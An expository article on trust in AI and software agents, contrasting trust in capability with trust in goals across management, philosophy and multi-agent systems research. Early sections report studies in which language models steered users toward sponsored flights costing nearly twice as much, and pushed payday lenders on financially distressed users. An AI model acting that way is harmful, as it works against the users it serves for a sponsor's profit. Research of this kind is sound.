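# Trust in an agent's capabilities and trust in its goals, and why goals are hard to model in open systems

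## Two questions to ask about another agent

In philosophy and computer science, an agent is anything that acts in pursuit of goals, whether its own or its owner's. People, companies, robots and computer programs can all be agents. An agent that hands a task to another takes two risks. The other agent may be unable to do the task, or it may be able but do something else because it has different goals or serves someone else. Much of the study of trust concerns how to judge these risks in advance. Researchers study trust in philosophy, psychology, management and multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that deals with systems in which many agents act and affect one another.

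A traveller who asks an unfamiliar software agent to find a flight to Mumbai, book it and pay for it with her card may find that the agent gets stuck. Bain & Company's *Is the Airline Industry Ready for Agent-Led Bookings?* reports trials in which browser agents, which click through a website as a person would, regularly stalled on date pickers and fare selectors. They looped for 10 to 20 minutes, then gave up and sent the user to a travel agency or a price-comparison site. Agents have less trouble when a company connects them directly to its booking and payment systems. Fliggy, a travel service on the Alibaba platform, does this through the Qwen app. According to PhocusWire's *AI booking push continues despite OpenAI strategic shift*, Fliggy finds that AI-driven booking now turns enquiries into sales at about the same rate as ordinary booking.

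An agent that can use a booking page may still book the wrong flight on purpose. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models, all from 2025 or earlier, as booking assistants whose owner earns commission from certain airlines. The owner's instructions suggested favouring those airlines but did not require it. Each model had to choose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half of the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

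Lack of skill does not explain this. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) reran the test on twelve models. Ten were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and those ten picked the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. When the user's message also asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rate fell to 1%. The extra request was about thirty tokens long (a sentence or two) and contained no new information about the flights, so the models must already have been able to compare fares. If a sentence or two can reverse such an agent's goal, there is also reason for some caution in saying that it has a single goal.

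The traveller here is the trustor, the agent that relies on another, and the booking program is the trustee, the agent she relies on. To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will behave in a certain way, whatever its motives, so people can rely on bridges and alarm clocks as well as on each other. Capability trust is the trustor's belief that the trustee can do a given task. Goal trust is the belief that the trustee's goals and intentions will lead it to do the task as the trustor needs. A booking agent whose only goal is to earn its fee can merit goal trust if the fee depends on finding the cheapest seat, even if it has no affection for the trustor and doesn't share the trustor's purpose.

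### The same division under other names

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a standard version of the distinction in management research. It reviews some two dozen earlier accounts of what leads one person to trust another, which name between one and ten characteristics of the trustee, and reduces these to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is the set of skills that gives the trustee influence within some domain. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do the trustor good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so a dealer who faithfully follows the principle of profit at any cost lacks integrity in this sense unless the customer accepts that principle.

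Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. Mayer and colleagues give the example of a junior employee looking for a mentor. A senior colleague who knows the profession and the company could help her, but might not. Even if the colleague is also known for honourable dealing, she may hesitate to confess a mistake, since a manager with no particular attachment to her might use the information in whatever way helps the company most. A well-meaning colleague without ability may not know who should hear what, and can seriously harm her career. Mayer and colleagues also proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that integrity matters most at the start, when the trustor can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more later, because the trustor has to deal with the trustee to see it.

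Capability trust rests on ability. Benevolence and integrity both bear on goal trust, as two different reasons a trustee might use its ability as the trustor needs. Other writers draw the same distinction in other terms. In the Yale studies of persuasion, Hovland, Janis and Kelley (1953) separated a speaker's expertise from the speaker's motive to lie, and Deutsch (1960) wrote of ability and intention. Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, who brought a psychological account of trust into research on software agents, use competence and disposition. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, use competence and alignment, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) uses the same pair as "competence trust" and "alignment trust".

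| Source | Is the trustee able? | Will it act as the trustor needs? |
|---|---|---|
| Hovland, Janis and Kelley | expertise | motive to lie, or its absence |
| Deutsch | ability | intention |
| Mayer and colleagues | ability | benevolence, integrity |
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | competence | disposition (also "willingness") |
| Manzini and colleagues | competence | alignment |

The terms in the right-hand column differ in meaning. Unlike benevolence, willingness can include a trustee who helps only for money. Alignment covers more than the agent, because Manzini and colleagues treat an AI assistant's developers as a second target of trust, with their own interests. The models that pushed the more expensive ticket in the flight test were following hints from the company running them, so a traveller who asked only whether the program was trying to help her would have overlooked the company,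 which was the more important party.

Authors also define "trust" differently. Mayer and colleagues define it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party whom one may be unable to monitor or control, and treat beliefs about ability, benevolence and integrity as contributing to that willingness. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as a belief that the other party will do what it says, or will reciprocate, when it could gain more by defecting. Capability trust and goal trust are also beliefs, so in Mayer and colleagues' terms they are perceptions of the trustee that precede the decision to take a risk. Neither is the same as finding the trustee predictable. For example, employees can predict that a boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news will do so again, and they withhold bad news for that reason.

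### Trust in whom, and for what

Trust is specific to a task. Mayer and colleagues describe a technical specialist whose coworkers would trust them with an analysis but not with the first call to an important customer. Manzini and colleagues say more generally that A can trust B with regard to X, and C with regard to Y.

An agent's goals can vary with the situation, just as its abilities can, though this is easier to forget for goals. Maier and colleagues instructed models to promote sponsors in two settings. In one, the user brought a mathematics problem that the model could solve unaided, and the sponsors sold study help. In the other, the user described financial distress, and the sponsors were payday lenders, who make short-term loans at very high cost. OpenAI's GPT-4o promoted a sponsor in 4% of the mathematics trials and in all 100 loan trials. The researchers used a crude measure,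 searching each reply for the sponsors' names and a few stock phrases, but that does not explain so large a gap. Someone who had watched GPT-4o only on mathematics would have wrongly expected it to side with the user on loans too.

Accounts differ on what fills the third place in the relation. In one variant in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust*, from the philosopher Annette Baier, A trusts B with some valued *item*. The traveller's card fits this well, because she entrusts the agent with her money as well as with a job. The same notes include Karen Jones's point that a neutral space lies between trust and distrust. A traveller who has never heard of the booking agent is in that space, because she has no grounds for either suspicion or confidence.

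Trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, so a traveller may trust an agent that betrays her or avoid one that would have served her well. Part of this mismatch comes from the trustor's own character. Mayer and colleagues use the term "propensity to trust" for a general readiness to trust that differs from person to person and operates before the trustor knows anything about the trustee. The rest comes from the evidence available to her. Manzini and colleagues think trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but because a trustor can only go by the evidence she has, they count trust as justified when it is reasonable given that evidence. They add that the more evidence she has, the less she needs to trust.

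### Beliefs, desires and intentions

It is hard to discuss evidence about a trustee's goals without a model of how goals lead to action. Researchers on software agents have long used the belief-desire-intention model, which grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of human practical reasoning. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) explain its three components using an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport. *Beliefs* are the system's information about the world, such as wind readings from some aircraft at certain times, and they may be incomplete or false. *Desires* are its objectives and the value it places on each. It may have to land one flight at 19:00 and another at 19:01 while getting as many aircraft as possible onto the runway, and it may be unable to do all of this at once. *Intentions* are the course of action it has currently chosen.

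Rao and Georgeff use "goals" in a stricter sense than "desires", which may contradict one another. More commonly, a goal is just an end state that the agent wants to reach. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues use the example of a missed train to explain why goals are useful. A person who misses a train can recover because she knows where she is and remembers where she was trying to go. Ordinary software executes each step without storing the reason for it, so it cannot recover in this way unless a programmer anticipated the problem.

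Intentions need to be treated separately because the world changes while an agent is thinking. Under classical decision theory, the agent would work out the best action again after every change, and more changes would happen while it did so. A conventional program would ignore the changes and carry on. Georgeff argued that an agent instead has to commit to a plan and reconsider it only at crucial moments. He drew on an experiment in which a simulated robot moved around a grid collecting points that appeared, vanished and changed in value.

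The vocabulary distinguishes failures that look the same from outside. Suppose the booking agent buys the more expensive ticket. It may wrongly believe the cheaper flight is full. It may have chosen the expensive flight when no other was on sale and never checked again. Or it may want the commission. The first two are faults of information and planning that count against the agent's capability, while the third is a reason to withdraw trust in its goals.

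The model fits some agents better than others. Rao and Georgeff describe systems whose programmers built in the three components, perhaps just as a variable or a database. Nobody wrote a list of desires into a language model, and Manzini and colleagues think it is not obvious that AI assistants can have intentions at all. Critics in the 1990s already thought the basic model was poorly suited to agents that learn, and complained that it made no special provision for interacting with other agents. Martha Pollack, one of Georgeff's co-authors, saw no evidence that Bratman's central idea ruled out learning or interaction. An observer can still use the three terms to organise guesses about an agent that lacks these components, but the guesses may be wrong in ways that reading a database would not be.

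### Open systems

An open system is one that agents from different builders and owners can enter and leave, with no one controlling their design. An agent's design is how it turns what it wants and believes into action, including its architecture, training and limits. Ramchurn and colleagues, whose examples include peer-to-peer networks, web services and online commerce, describe several difficulties with these systems. The agents represent stakeholders with different aims, so the most plausible assumption is that each agent looks after its own interest. They also differ in policies, abilities and roles. For example, several may offer the same service at different speeds and levels of quality. They can trade and form coalitions under many different sets of rules. And because they can come and go as they please, a seller can deliver poor goods, leave as soon as it is paid, and return under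 a new name with a clean record.

When a team of agents has one owner, as in an air-traffic system like the one in Sydney, the developers decide what each agent is for. They can look up an agent's goal, so they mostly need to worry about whether it works. The traveller's agent can't look up the goals of an airline's sales agent, a payment service or a reseller that appeared last week. Single ownership is not a complete safeguard, though, when owners train their agents instead of writing them line by line. Manzini and colleagues point out that systems that learn from experience can depart from their developers' intentions.

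Researchers disagree about whether a trustor in an open system needs to treat trust in an agent's capabilities and trust in its goals separately. If an agent has handled 990 of its last 1,000 bookings well, it may not seem to matter whether lack of skill or greed caused the other ten failures. Others expect the cause to matter as soon as the agent's incentives change. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, since the same purchase can result from a false belief, an outdated plan or a sponsor's commission.

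Researchers also disagree about whether agents in open systems need to judge each other's goals. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish individual-level trust, which is one agent's beliefs about another's honesty, from system-level trust, which comes from rules that leave agents little choice but to behave well. One of their examples is the Vickrey auction, where bids are sealed and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidding more than the item is worth to her risks overpaying, and bidding less risks losing it, so each bidder does best to bid exactly what it is worth, without guessing the other bidders' motives. However, only the auctioneer sees all the bids, and he can raise the price by inventing a second-highest bid just below the winning one. Unless a further protocol lets the bidders check the result, they still have to judge the auctioneer's goals.

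## The view that trust is a set of beliefs about another mind

Castelfranchi and Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, think that a trustor does need to judge a trustee's abilities and intentions separately. They set out their model for software agents in *Principles of Trust for MAS. Cognitive Anatomy, Social Importance, and Quantification* (1998) and defended it against economists and game theorists in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). Their opponents included Diego Gambetta, who held that trusting someone means thinking it probable enough that they will act helpfully or at least harmlessly, and Oliver Williamson, who concluded that the word "trust" adds nothing to a discussion of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree with Williamson that if trust were only a probability, social scientists could drop the word. But they think the probability is derived from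 other beliefs, and that a trustor who keeps only the number loses the information she most needs. They still argued for a "non-reductive definition" in their handbook chapter *Trust* (2020).

### Seven beliefs

In this model, trust always concerns an action and a goal that the action serves. The traveller trusts the booking agent to book a flight, which serves her goal of getting to Mumbai. Only an agent with goals and beliefs can trust, since an agent that wants nothing has nothing to gain or lose from what others do. The trustee can be as simple as a tool, and Castelfranchi and Falcone treat reliance on tools as a basic form of trust. When the trustee has a mind, they list seven beliefs that the truster holds about the trustee and the situation.

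| Belief | What the traveller believes |
|---|---|
| Competence | The agent can find and book a suitable flight. |
| Disposition | The agent will actually do it. |
| Dependence | She needs the agent, or is at least better off using it. |
| Fulfilment | She will get her ticket, thanks to the agent. |
| Willingness | The agent has decided to book the flight and intends to do so. |
| Persistence | The agent will stick to that intention and has no serious conflict about it. |
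| Self-confidence | The agent knows that it can book the flight. |

The beliefs overlap. Belief in disposition is the general expectation that the trustee will act. For an alarm clock, this means only that the mechanism will work. If the trustee has intentions, its willingness and persistence explain why it will act. Belief in dependence is as much about the trustor's own position as about the trustee. A person can believe in fulfilment without holding the other beliefs, because they can be confident that something will happen without knowing who or what will bring it about.

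Competence matches capability trust, and willingness and persistence, whatever the motive behind them, make up most of goal trust.

A trustor has to attribute mental states to a trustee to believe that it intends something, will not change its mind and knows its own abilities. Castelfranchi and Falcone conclude that a trustor needs a theory of the trustee's mind, which may also cover its personality, values and goodwill. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others and to use these to predict their behavior.

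That conclusion is stronger than some of Castelfranchi and Falcone's own remarks allow. In a footnote, they accept that trust can be rational when it rests only on repeated experience, with no model of how the result comes about. A traveller who has booked fifty flights through the same agent may expect the fifty-first to go well without any view about what the agent wants. So a theory of the trustee's mind seems to be one good basis for trust, but perhaps not a necessary one.

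### What a single probability leaves out

In one argument, Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father, Mr Brown, whose daughter is out with a young man from her brother's school. Mr Brown asks his son about the young man's upbringing, character and morals, not about the probability that the young man will assault her. He has no interest in the young man's artistic talent or the colour of his car. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a theory containing only a probability cannot explain why Mr Brown asks some questions and not others, or why an answer about honesty should change that probability.

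A defender of probability could reply that a fact matters if it changes the odds, and that statistics can reveal which facts do. But statistics require many similar cases. Mr Brown is judging one young man on one evening, so he has to use what he already believes about how character leads to conduct.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also divide the causes of success into internal causes, which are the trustee's ability and willingness, and external causes in its surroundings, which are opportunities, resources and interference from others. A booking can fail because the agent is clumsy or disloyal, but also because the airline's website is down.

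The first of two reasons given for keeping the causes apart is that people may decide differently even when the overall odds are the same. Someone might bet on a person they trust completely who faces a very hard task, yet refuse to bet on a person they doubt who faces an easy one. This is a plausible account of how people decide, but it doesn't show that they *should* decide this way. If the odds and stakes are equal and the trustor cares only about the result, the bets are equally good.

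Their other reason, which is more persuasive, is that a trustor can often improve the odds, and what she should do depends on whether the problem lies in the surroundings or in the trustee. She can seek guarantees, rules or protection from interference if the surroundings are bad, and offer training or work on the trustee's motives if the weakness is in the trustee, but neither kind of remedy does much for the other problem.

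The causes can also compensate for one another. A trustor needs less trust in the trustee when the surroundings are safe, and she can accept less monitoring when she trusts the trustee strongly. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's view, a trustor who relies on surveillance still trusts, but more of her trust rests on the surroundings, so they object to saying that surveillance replaces trust.

### The formula

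Castelfranchi and Falcone turn the beliefs into a number by multiplying their strengths:

degree of trust = credibility of opportunity × credibility of ability × credibility of willingness

credibility of willingness = credibility of intention × credibility of persistence

Credibility is how strongly the trustor holds a belief, on a scale from 0 to 1. Opportunity covers the external conditions. Dependence, fulfilment and self-confidence do not have their own factors.

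Suppose that the traveller is choosing between two hypothetical booking agents, P and Q, and that conditions are perfect, so opportunity is 1. P means well but often gets lost on booking pages. She puts its ability at 0.6 and its willingness at 0.9. Q is skilful but may favour an airline that pays it commission, so she puts its ability at 0.9 and its willingness at 0.6. Their scores are the same:

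P: 1 × 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Q: 1 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

Now she makes the task easier, perhaps by choosing an airline that takes bookings through a direct connection. If this raises P's ability to 0.9, its score rises to 0.81. The same change hardly helps Q, because its unchanged willingness would limit its score to 0.6 even with perfect ability. Q needs an incentive, such as a fee that depends on finding the cheapest suitable fare. If the incentive raises its willingness to 0.9, Q also scores 0.81.

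A traveller who knew only the figure 0.54 could not tell which change to pay for. Q's willingness of 0.6 is ambiguous in the same way. It might mean that Q may not intend to act but would certainly follow through if it did, or that Q firmly intends to act but might give up halfway. An incentive suits the first case, while a deadline or a reminder might be enough in the second. The example supports keeping the beliefs separate. It also means that Castelfranchi and Falcone's own degree of trust, taken alone, discards the same information as the single probability they criticise.

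The meaning of the inputs is not entirely clear, because Castelfranchi and Falcone say that credibility expresses both how probable a fact is and how far the trustor trusts her belief about it. The traveller might put P's ability at 0.6 because she has watched it succeed on 600 of 1,000 bookings, or because a stranger told her it was fairly good. More evidence would probably change the second estimate a lot and the first hardly at all, but both enter the formula as 0.6. Castelfranchi and Falcone do offer a rule for when to stop looking for evidence, which is when the effort or expense of learning more would outweigh its benefit to the trustor's decision.

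### Are the beliefs independent?

Castelfranchi and Falcone assume that the strengths of the beliefs are independent of each other. Without that assumption, multiplying the strengths doesn't give the chance that all the conditions hold.

The assumption that ability and willingness are independent matters most when the trustor doubts both. If P's figures are treated as probabilities, P has a 0.6 chance of being able and a 0.9 chance of being willing. The chance that it is both must lie between 0.5 and 0.6, however closely the two are connected, so the product, 0.54, is off by at most 0.06. For an agent with 0.6 on each, the chance could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6, so the product, 0.36, could be off by as much as 0.24.

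On Castelfranchi and Falcone's own account, ability affects opportunity, because an able trustee can create opportunities and deal with obstacles. A trustee that doubts its own ability may also be less inclined to try. Falcone and Miceli, in *The complex relationship between trusting and being trustworthy*, identify three mental paths by which a trustor's trust can make a trustee more trustworthy. In those cases the trustor cannot fix an estimate of the trustee's willingness and then decide whether to trust, because her decision changes that willingness.

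People also connect morality and competence when they judge others. *Unethical and Inept?* reports six studies with 1,567 participants, who rated people as less competent if those people had cheated on laboratory tasks, acted selfishly in economic games or received low morality ratings from coworkers. People generally say, however, that the two are independent.

This habit can make the formula count one piece of evidence twice. Suppose the traveller catches a good agent, with 0.9 for both ability and willingness, in a lie. If she lowers only its willingness, to 0.6, its score falls from 0.81 to 0.54. If she also lowers its ability to 0.6, the score falls to 0.36. Lowering both could be reasonable, but only if agents that lie also tend to be worse at booking flights, for instance because they lie to hide mistakes.

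### When ability makes things worse

The formula also implies that greater ability always helps, since raising any factor raises the product. This is false when a trustee can use its ability against the trustor.

As an illustration, suppose that an agent with the traveller's card has a 0.6 chance of being well disposed to her. If it is able and well disposed, she gains 100. If it is able and badly disposed, it uses the card for its own ends and she loses 200. If it isn't able, nothing happens either way. The expected value of relying on it is:

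ability × (0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200) = ability × (−20)

She can expect to lose 18 with the agent whose ability is 0.9 and 6 with the one whose ability is 0.3. She would do best to use neither. The abler agent is the worse choice of the two, even though the degree of trust in it is three times as high (0.54 against 0.18).

The formula goes wrong here because it gives only the chance of success, and so treats every failure alike. An agent that cannot use the booking page leaves the traveller no worse off, while an agent needs some ability to steal from her. If she assumed that every failure cost her 200, she would expect to lose 38 with the abler agent and 146 with the less able one, and would wrongly rank the abler agent higher.

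In this example, greater ability helps only if the chance of good disposition is above two thirds, where the possible gain balances the possible loss. At 0.7, the more able agent is worth 9 and the other 3. The trustor needs separate estimates of ability and disposition to work this out, so the example supports Castelfranchi and Falcone's distinction between them but counts against the way they combine the two.

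Their model also includes a limit on acceptable damage, which can rule out a choice whatever the odds and the possible reward. They add it because two people with the same degree of trust may accept different amounts of risk, and some dangers may seem intolerable however unlikely they are. But the limit would rule out both agents here or neither, depending on whether it is below or above 200, so it can protect the traveller without helping her identify the more dangerous agent.

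People seem to grasp this point without any arithmetic. Landy, Piazza and Goodwin (2016) argue in *When It's Bad to Be Friendly and Smart* that people use someone's morality to judge their likely intentions, and their competence and sociability to judge whether they will carry them out. Across several studies, participants valued competence highly in moral people and less in immoral ones. In an experiment described in Chicago Booth's *Morality*, participants imagined moral and immoral acquaintances and preferred the immoral ones to be *less* competent. Participants were judging character, not deciding whether to hand over a task, but their judgements are hard to reconcile with a rule that more ability always means more trust.

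### Putting the theory into logic

Anyone who wants to build the theory into software has to say exactly what each belief means. Herzig, Lorini and colleagues, in *Prolegomena for a logic of trust and reputation*, attempted this with Castelfranchi as one of their co-authors. They used modal logic, which adds operators such as "agent i believes that" and "after agent j does this action, it will be true that" to ordinary logic. They reduced the theory to four conditions. Agent i trusts agent j to do an action in order to achieve a goal if:

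1. i has the goal;
2. i believes that j is capable of the action;
3. i believes that j has the power to achieve the goal by doing the action;
4. i believes that j intends to do the action.

To trust a seller to send a product, a buyer i must want the product and believe that the seller can send it, that sending it will put it in i's hands, and that the seller intends to send it. Each condition is defined in simpler terms. Having a goal means preferring futures in which it eventually comes true. An agent is capable of an action if it is possible for the agent to carry it out. An agent has the power to achieve a goal through an action if the goal is true after every possible way of carrying the action out. An agent intends an action if it prefers to do it here and now.

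This version omits the original theory's separate conditions for dependence, persistence and self-confidence. Herzig and colleagues also note that power ought to include the agent's awareness of what it can do, since a thief cannot open a safe without knowing the combination, but they leave this out to keep the logic simple.

Castelfranchi and Falcone count ability as internal to the trustee, whereas Herzig and colleagues connect capability and power with external causes and only intention with internal ones. The difference affects how a trustor would describe an ordinary failure. If an agent gets stuck on an airline's date picker, the trustor can blame the agent's lack of skill or a badly designed page, and the theory doesn't settle which.

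The four conditions describe what Herzig and colleagues call occurrent trust, which concerns what the trustee is about to do. Often a trustor wants to know whether she could rely on someone later, so Herzig and colleagues also define dispositional trust. Here the trustor thinks she may one day have the goal, and believes that from now on the trustee will be capable, have the power and intend to act whenever certain conditions hold. They prove that dispositional trust leads to occurrent trust once the trustor has the goal and believes those conditions hold.

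The proof does not specify the conditions. Capability may require that the seller is well and has an address for the buyer. Power requires that the address is correct and the postal workers are not on strike. Herzig and colleagues call the conditions for intention the "most delicate" to specify. The seller may act because the buyer has paid and can prove it, or because the seller fears punishment, follows a rule or is kind, but none of these reasons is necessary.

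Herzig and colleagues' logic can express particular cases, such as a trustee that intends to do whatever it believes the trustor wants, or whatever it believes it has an obligation to do. But someone has to decide which case applies to the seller at hand. Herzig and colleagues say that the conditions are not a matter of logic and that they can say nothing more about them. A user can check whether a conclusion about trust follows from assumptions about a trustee's motives, but has to get those assumptions from elsewhere.

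In *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini also present a version that allows for differences of degree. It distinguishes beliefs that are certain from beliefs that are merely plausible, and defines comparative trust as well as distrust, mistrust and lack of trust.

### A working agent

A program needs numbers to decide whom to trust, and Hübner, Lorini and colleagues had to supply them in *From cognitive trust theories to computational trust*. They wrote an agent in Jason, a programming language built around beliefs, goals and intentions, and entered it in a simulation that trust researchers used as a common test, where agents appraise paintings for clients. Each agent is better at appraising some artistic periods than others, so it has to ask its rivals for opinions, and the rivals may lie. Accurate appraisers attract more clients and earn more money.

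Hübner and colleagues assumed in their version of the logic that an agent does an action if and only if it can do it and prefers to do it. Being capable of an action and intending it are therefore together equivalent to doing it. This let them replace separate beliefs about the other agent's capability and intention with a single belief that it will act.

The program estimates this from the other agent's response rate, the share of past requests for an opinion that it answered. An agent that answered 19 of 20 requests scores 0.95. The program accepts only agents that score above 0.9. It also keeps an image score for each rival in each artistic period, based on how close the rival's appraisals came to the true values. If the rival has not shown itself to be insincere and its image score is above 0.5, the program concludes that the rival has the power to give a good appraisal.

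Hübner and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. They also set a rival's starting image at 0.5 and gave recent results as much weight as all earlier ones combined. The program labels a rival insincere if one of its appraisals is wrong by more than ten times the painting's true value. This is an odd test of motive, because it can't detect deliberate undervaluation. Even an appraisal of zero is wrong by only one times the true value. The test can also label an honest beginner insincere for adding two extra zeros to an appraisal by mistake.

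The program uses the lower of the two belief strengths as its degree of trust, whereas Castelfranchi and Falcone would multiply them. This follows a rule in the logic of graded belief that an agent believes two things together at least as strongly as it believes the weaker of the two. The choice changes how agents rank. If we take the minimum, the booking agents P and Q each score 0.6, but so does a third agent with 0.6 for both ability and willingness, which would score only 0.36 by multiplication. Taking the minimum suits a trustor who thinks only the weakest point matters, but the score doesn't show that an agent with two weak points has more ways to fail than an agent with one.

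Despite these rough estimates, the agent finished in the group that came second against the four best entrants from the simulation's 2008 contest. Hübner and colleagues then compared four versions of the agent. One used both beliefs, one used only the belief about power, one used only the belief about action, and one trusted everybody. The other players were four honest agents, a cheat and two "lazy" agents, which claimed to be experts but sent no opinion when asked.

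The version that used both beliefs earned the most on average over ten runs. After an early period of trying different partners, it rarely asked the lazy agents for opinions. The version that used only the belief about power kept asking them as often as it asked the honest ones.

Hübner and colleagues describe the lazy agents as having the power to give opinions but no intention of doing so, and conclude that all the parts of the theory were useful. The experiment shows that an agent should track both whether others answer and how good their answers are, but not that it gains from modelling intentions, because the program never inferred any. A willing rival whose messages kept getting lost would have had the same response rate as a lazy one. Merging the two beliefs into one removed the difference between *cannot* and *will not*, which Castelfranchi and Falcone thought a trustor most needed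 to keep.

### Interpreting a failure

Staab and Engel (2008), in *Combining Cognitive with Computational Trust Reasoning*, described the same gap in general terms. Many trust systems compare what an agent delivered with what it agreed to deliver, and record a good or bad experience. This cannot separate incompetence from malice. They proposed that the trustor work out why a result occurred before using it in an ordinary statistical method to predict the next one. They expected that errors in this reasoning would not simply average out, because trust tends to reinforce itself and a few early mistakes can change how the whole system develops.

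One proposal is that a trustor should excuse a failure if the surroundings interfered, all comparable agents would have failed under the same conditions, and the agent tried its best. The trustor can sometimes check the first two conditions by looking at how other agents fared. But she already needs to know something about the agent's intentions to judge whether it tried its best.

Trust is also harder to judge when an agent relies on helpers that its user can't see. If a booking agent's payment service fails, a traveller who doesn't know about the service will blame the agent. If she does know, she has no reason to think less of the agent's own skill, but she may still want to avoid it while it depends on that service. Staab and Engel suggest that in such cases she should judge the agent and its helpers together.

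Language models offer another way to supply the judgements that programmers had to enter by hand, since they have learned from a great deal of human writing about motives and skills. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026) examined how GPT-J, a small and now old model, represents trust internally. They used short stories in which one colleague showed a quality or its opposite towards another, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. They measured how closely the pattern for trust matched the patterns for related ideas, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Willingness scored 0.89 and competence 0.85. Of five theories of trust, Castelfranchi and Falcone's had the highest average score, 0.73.

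That ranking is weak evidence for the theory. Mayer and colleagues' account came last with 0.45, mainly because benevolence and risk had negative scores. Without those two it would have averaged 0.72. A negative score for benevolence is also strange, and suggests that the method picked up something other than the intended meaning of the stories. Still, the results give some reason to think that the model associates trust with both willingness and competence.

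In an earlier pilot, *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?*, Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2025) gave four language models conversations between a professor and a prospective doctoral student, and asked them to assess each person's willingness and competence. Debnath scored the answers from 0 to 3 against her own reading, so the scores measure agreement with one person. In one conversation, the student had missed a second deadline after struggling to get a machine-learning model to work, and hadn't asked for help. On willingness, one language model agreed with Debnath completely, while two others agreed on only a few points.

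In Debnath's own reading, the professor doubts both Alex's willingness and his competence because of the missed deadlines. Alex's explanation points towards a lack of skill or judgement, but a student who had lost interest might also have given it.

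## The view that a record of behaviour is enough

On this view, a trustor can use the trustee's record to estimate how likely it is to do what she needs, without a theory of its mind. The professor could count the deadlines Alex has met and missed, and act on the resulting probability whether he missed them from a lack of skill or a lack of interest.

### Trust as calculated risk

Gambetta's definition comes from the end of *Trust: Making and Breaking Cooperative Relations* (1988), where he observed that the contributors were converging on a shared idea of trust. As quoted in *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993), it says that we trust someone when the probability that they will act helpfully or harmlessly is "high enough for us to consider" cooperating with them.

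The sociologist James Coleman offered a rule for what counts as high enough. He treated trust as a bet, which is worth placing if the chance of winning, relative to the chance of losing, is greater than the possible loss relative to the possible gain. If p is the probability that the other party comes through, this means:

p / (1 − p) > loss / gain, or p > loss / (loss + gain)

Someone who could gain $500 or lose $5,000 should go ahead if p is above 10/11, or about 0.91. The rule has no separate terms for skill and motive.

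*Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents* (Cohen, 2014) discusses at length Coleman's example of a Norwegian shipowner who needed £200,000 to pay an Amsterdam yard for repairs. He telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent him the money without a contract. Coleman thought the case clearly involved trust. Williamson replied in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993) that the bank lent because it knew the shipowner best and had the best prospect of future business with him. He argued that calling this trust adds nothing to the explanation.

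Williamson makes the same argument about commerce in general. Suppose a supplier must buy equipment useful for only one customer. The supplier will charge more if the customer might cancel, and less if the customer offers a safeguard, such as a cancellation penalty. If the price already reflects the risk and the safeguard, Williamson thinks trust adds nothing to the explanation. He calls calculated trust "a contradiction in terms" and reserves the word "trust" for personal relationships.

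Neither argument shows that a record is enough. Cohen distinguishes what trust is from why someone trusts, and points out that on Gambetta's definition a banker who lends on a gut feeling trusts in the same sense as one who has studied the accounts. The definition doesn't specify where the probability comes from, so beliefs about the shipowner's honesty could be part of the evidence. Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept this, since they think the probability rests on other beliefs.

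Williamson also makes strong assumptions about motives. He wants economists to give "opportunism", his term for pursuing self-interest with guile, the same status as bounded rationality, the limits on people's ability to reason and foresee. These are roughly the reasons for withholding goal trust and capability trust, respectively. He thinks most people do business honestly most of the time, and that safeguards exist to protect them from a determined minority. So although he supports dropping the word "trust", his work gives little support to the view that we can stop asking about goals.

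The best case for relying on a record comes from open software systems, where a trustor may not know whether she is dealing with a language model, a program with an explicit list of goals, or a person at a keyboard. She can still count successes and failures in the same way for all of them.

### From a record to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such counts into a probability with standard statistics. They suppose that the trustee succeeds with some unknown probability p. Before there is any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each success then makes high values more plausible, in proportion to p, and each failure makes low values more plausible, in proportion to 1 − p. After r successes and s failures, the plausibility of each value is proportional to:

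pʳ × (1 − p)ˢ

This curve is called a beta distribution, and its average is the estimate that the trustor uses:

estimate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

An agent that has handled eight bookings well and two badly scores 9/12, or 0.75. This is below its raw success rate of 0.8 because the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to every record. An agent with no record therefore scores 0.5, and a single success raises its score only to 0.67.

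With 80 successes and 20 failures, the estimate is 0.79. More importantly, the curve narrows, and its standard deviation falls from about 0.12 to 0.04. A trustor who keeps both counts can tell a well-supported estimate from a guess, which she could not do with the single credibility figures in Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula.

Jøsang and Ismail also allow for partial success. A customer whose ticket was right but arrived late might add 0.5 to each count.

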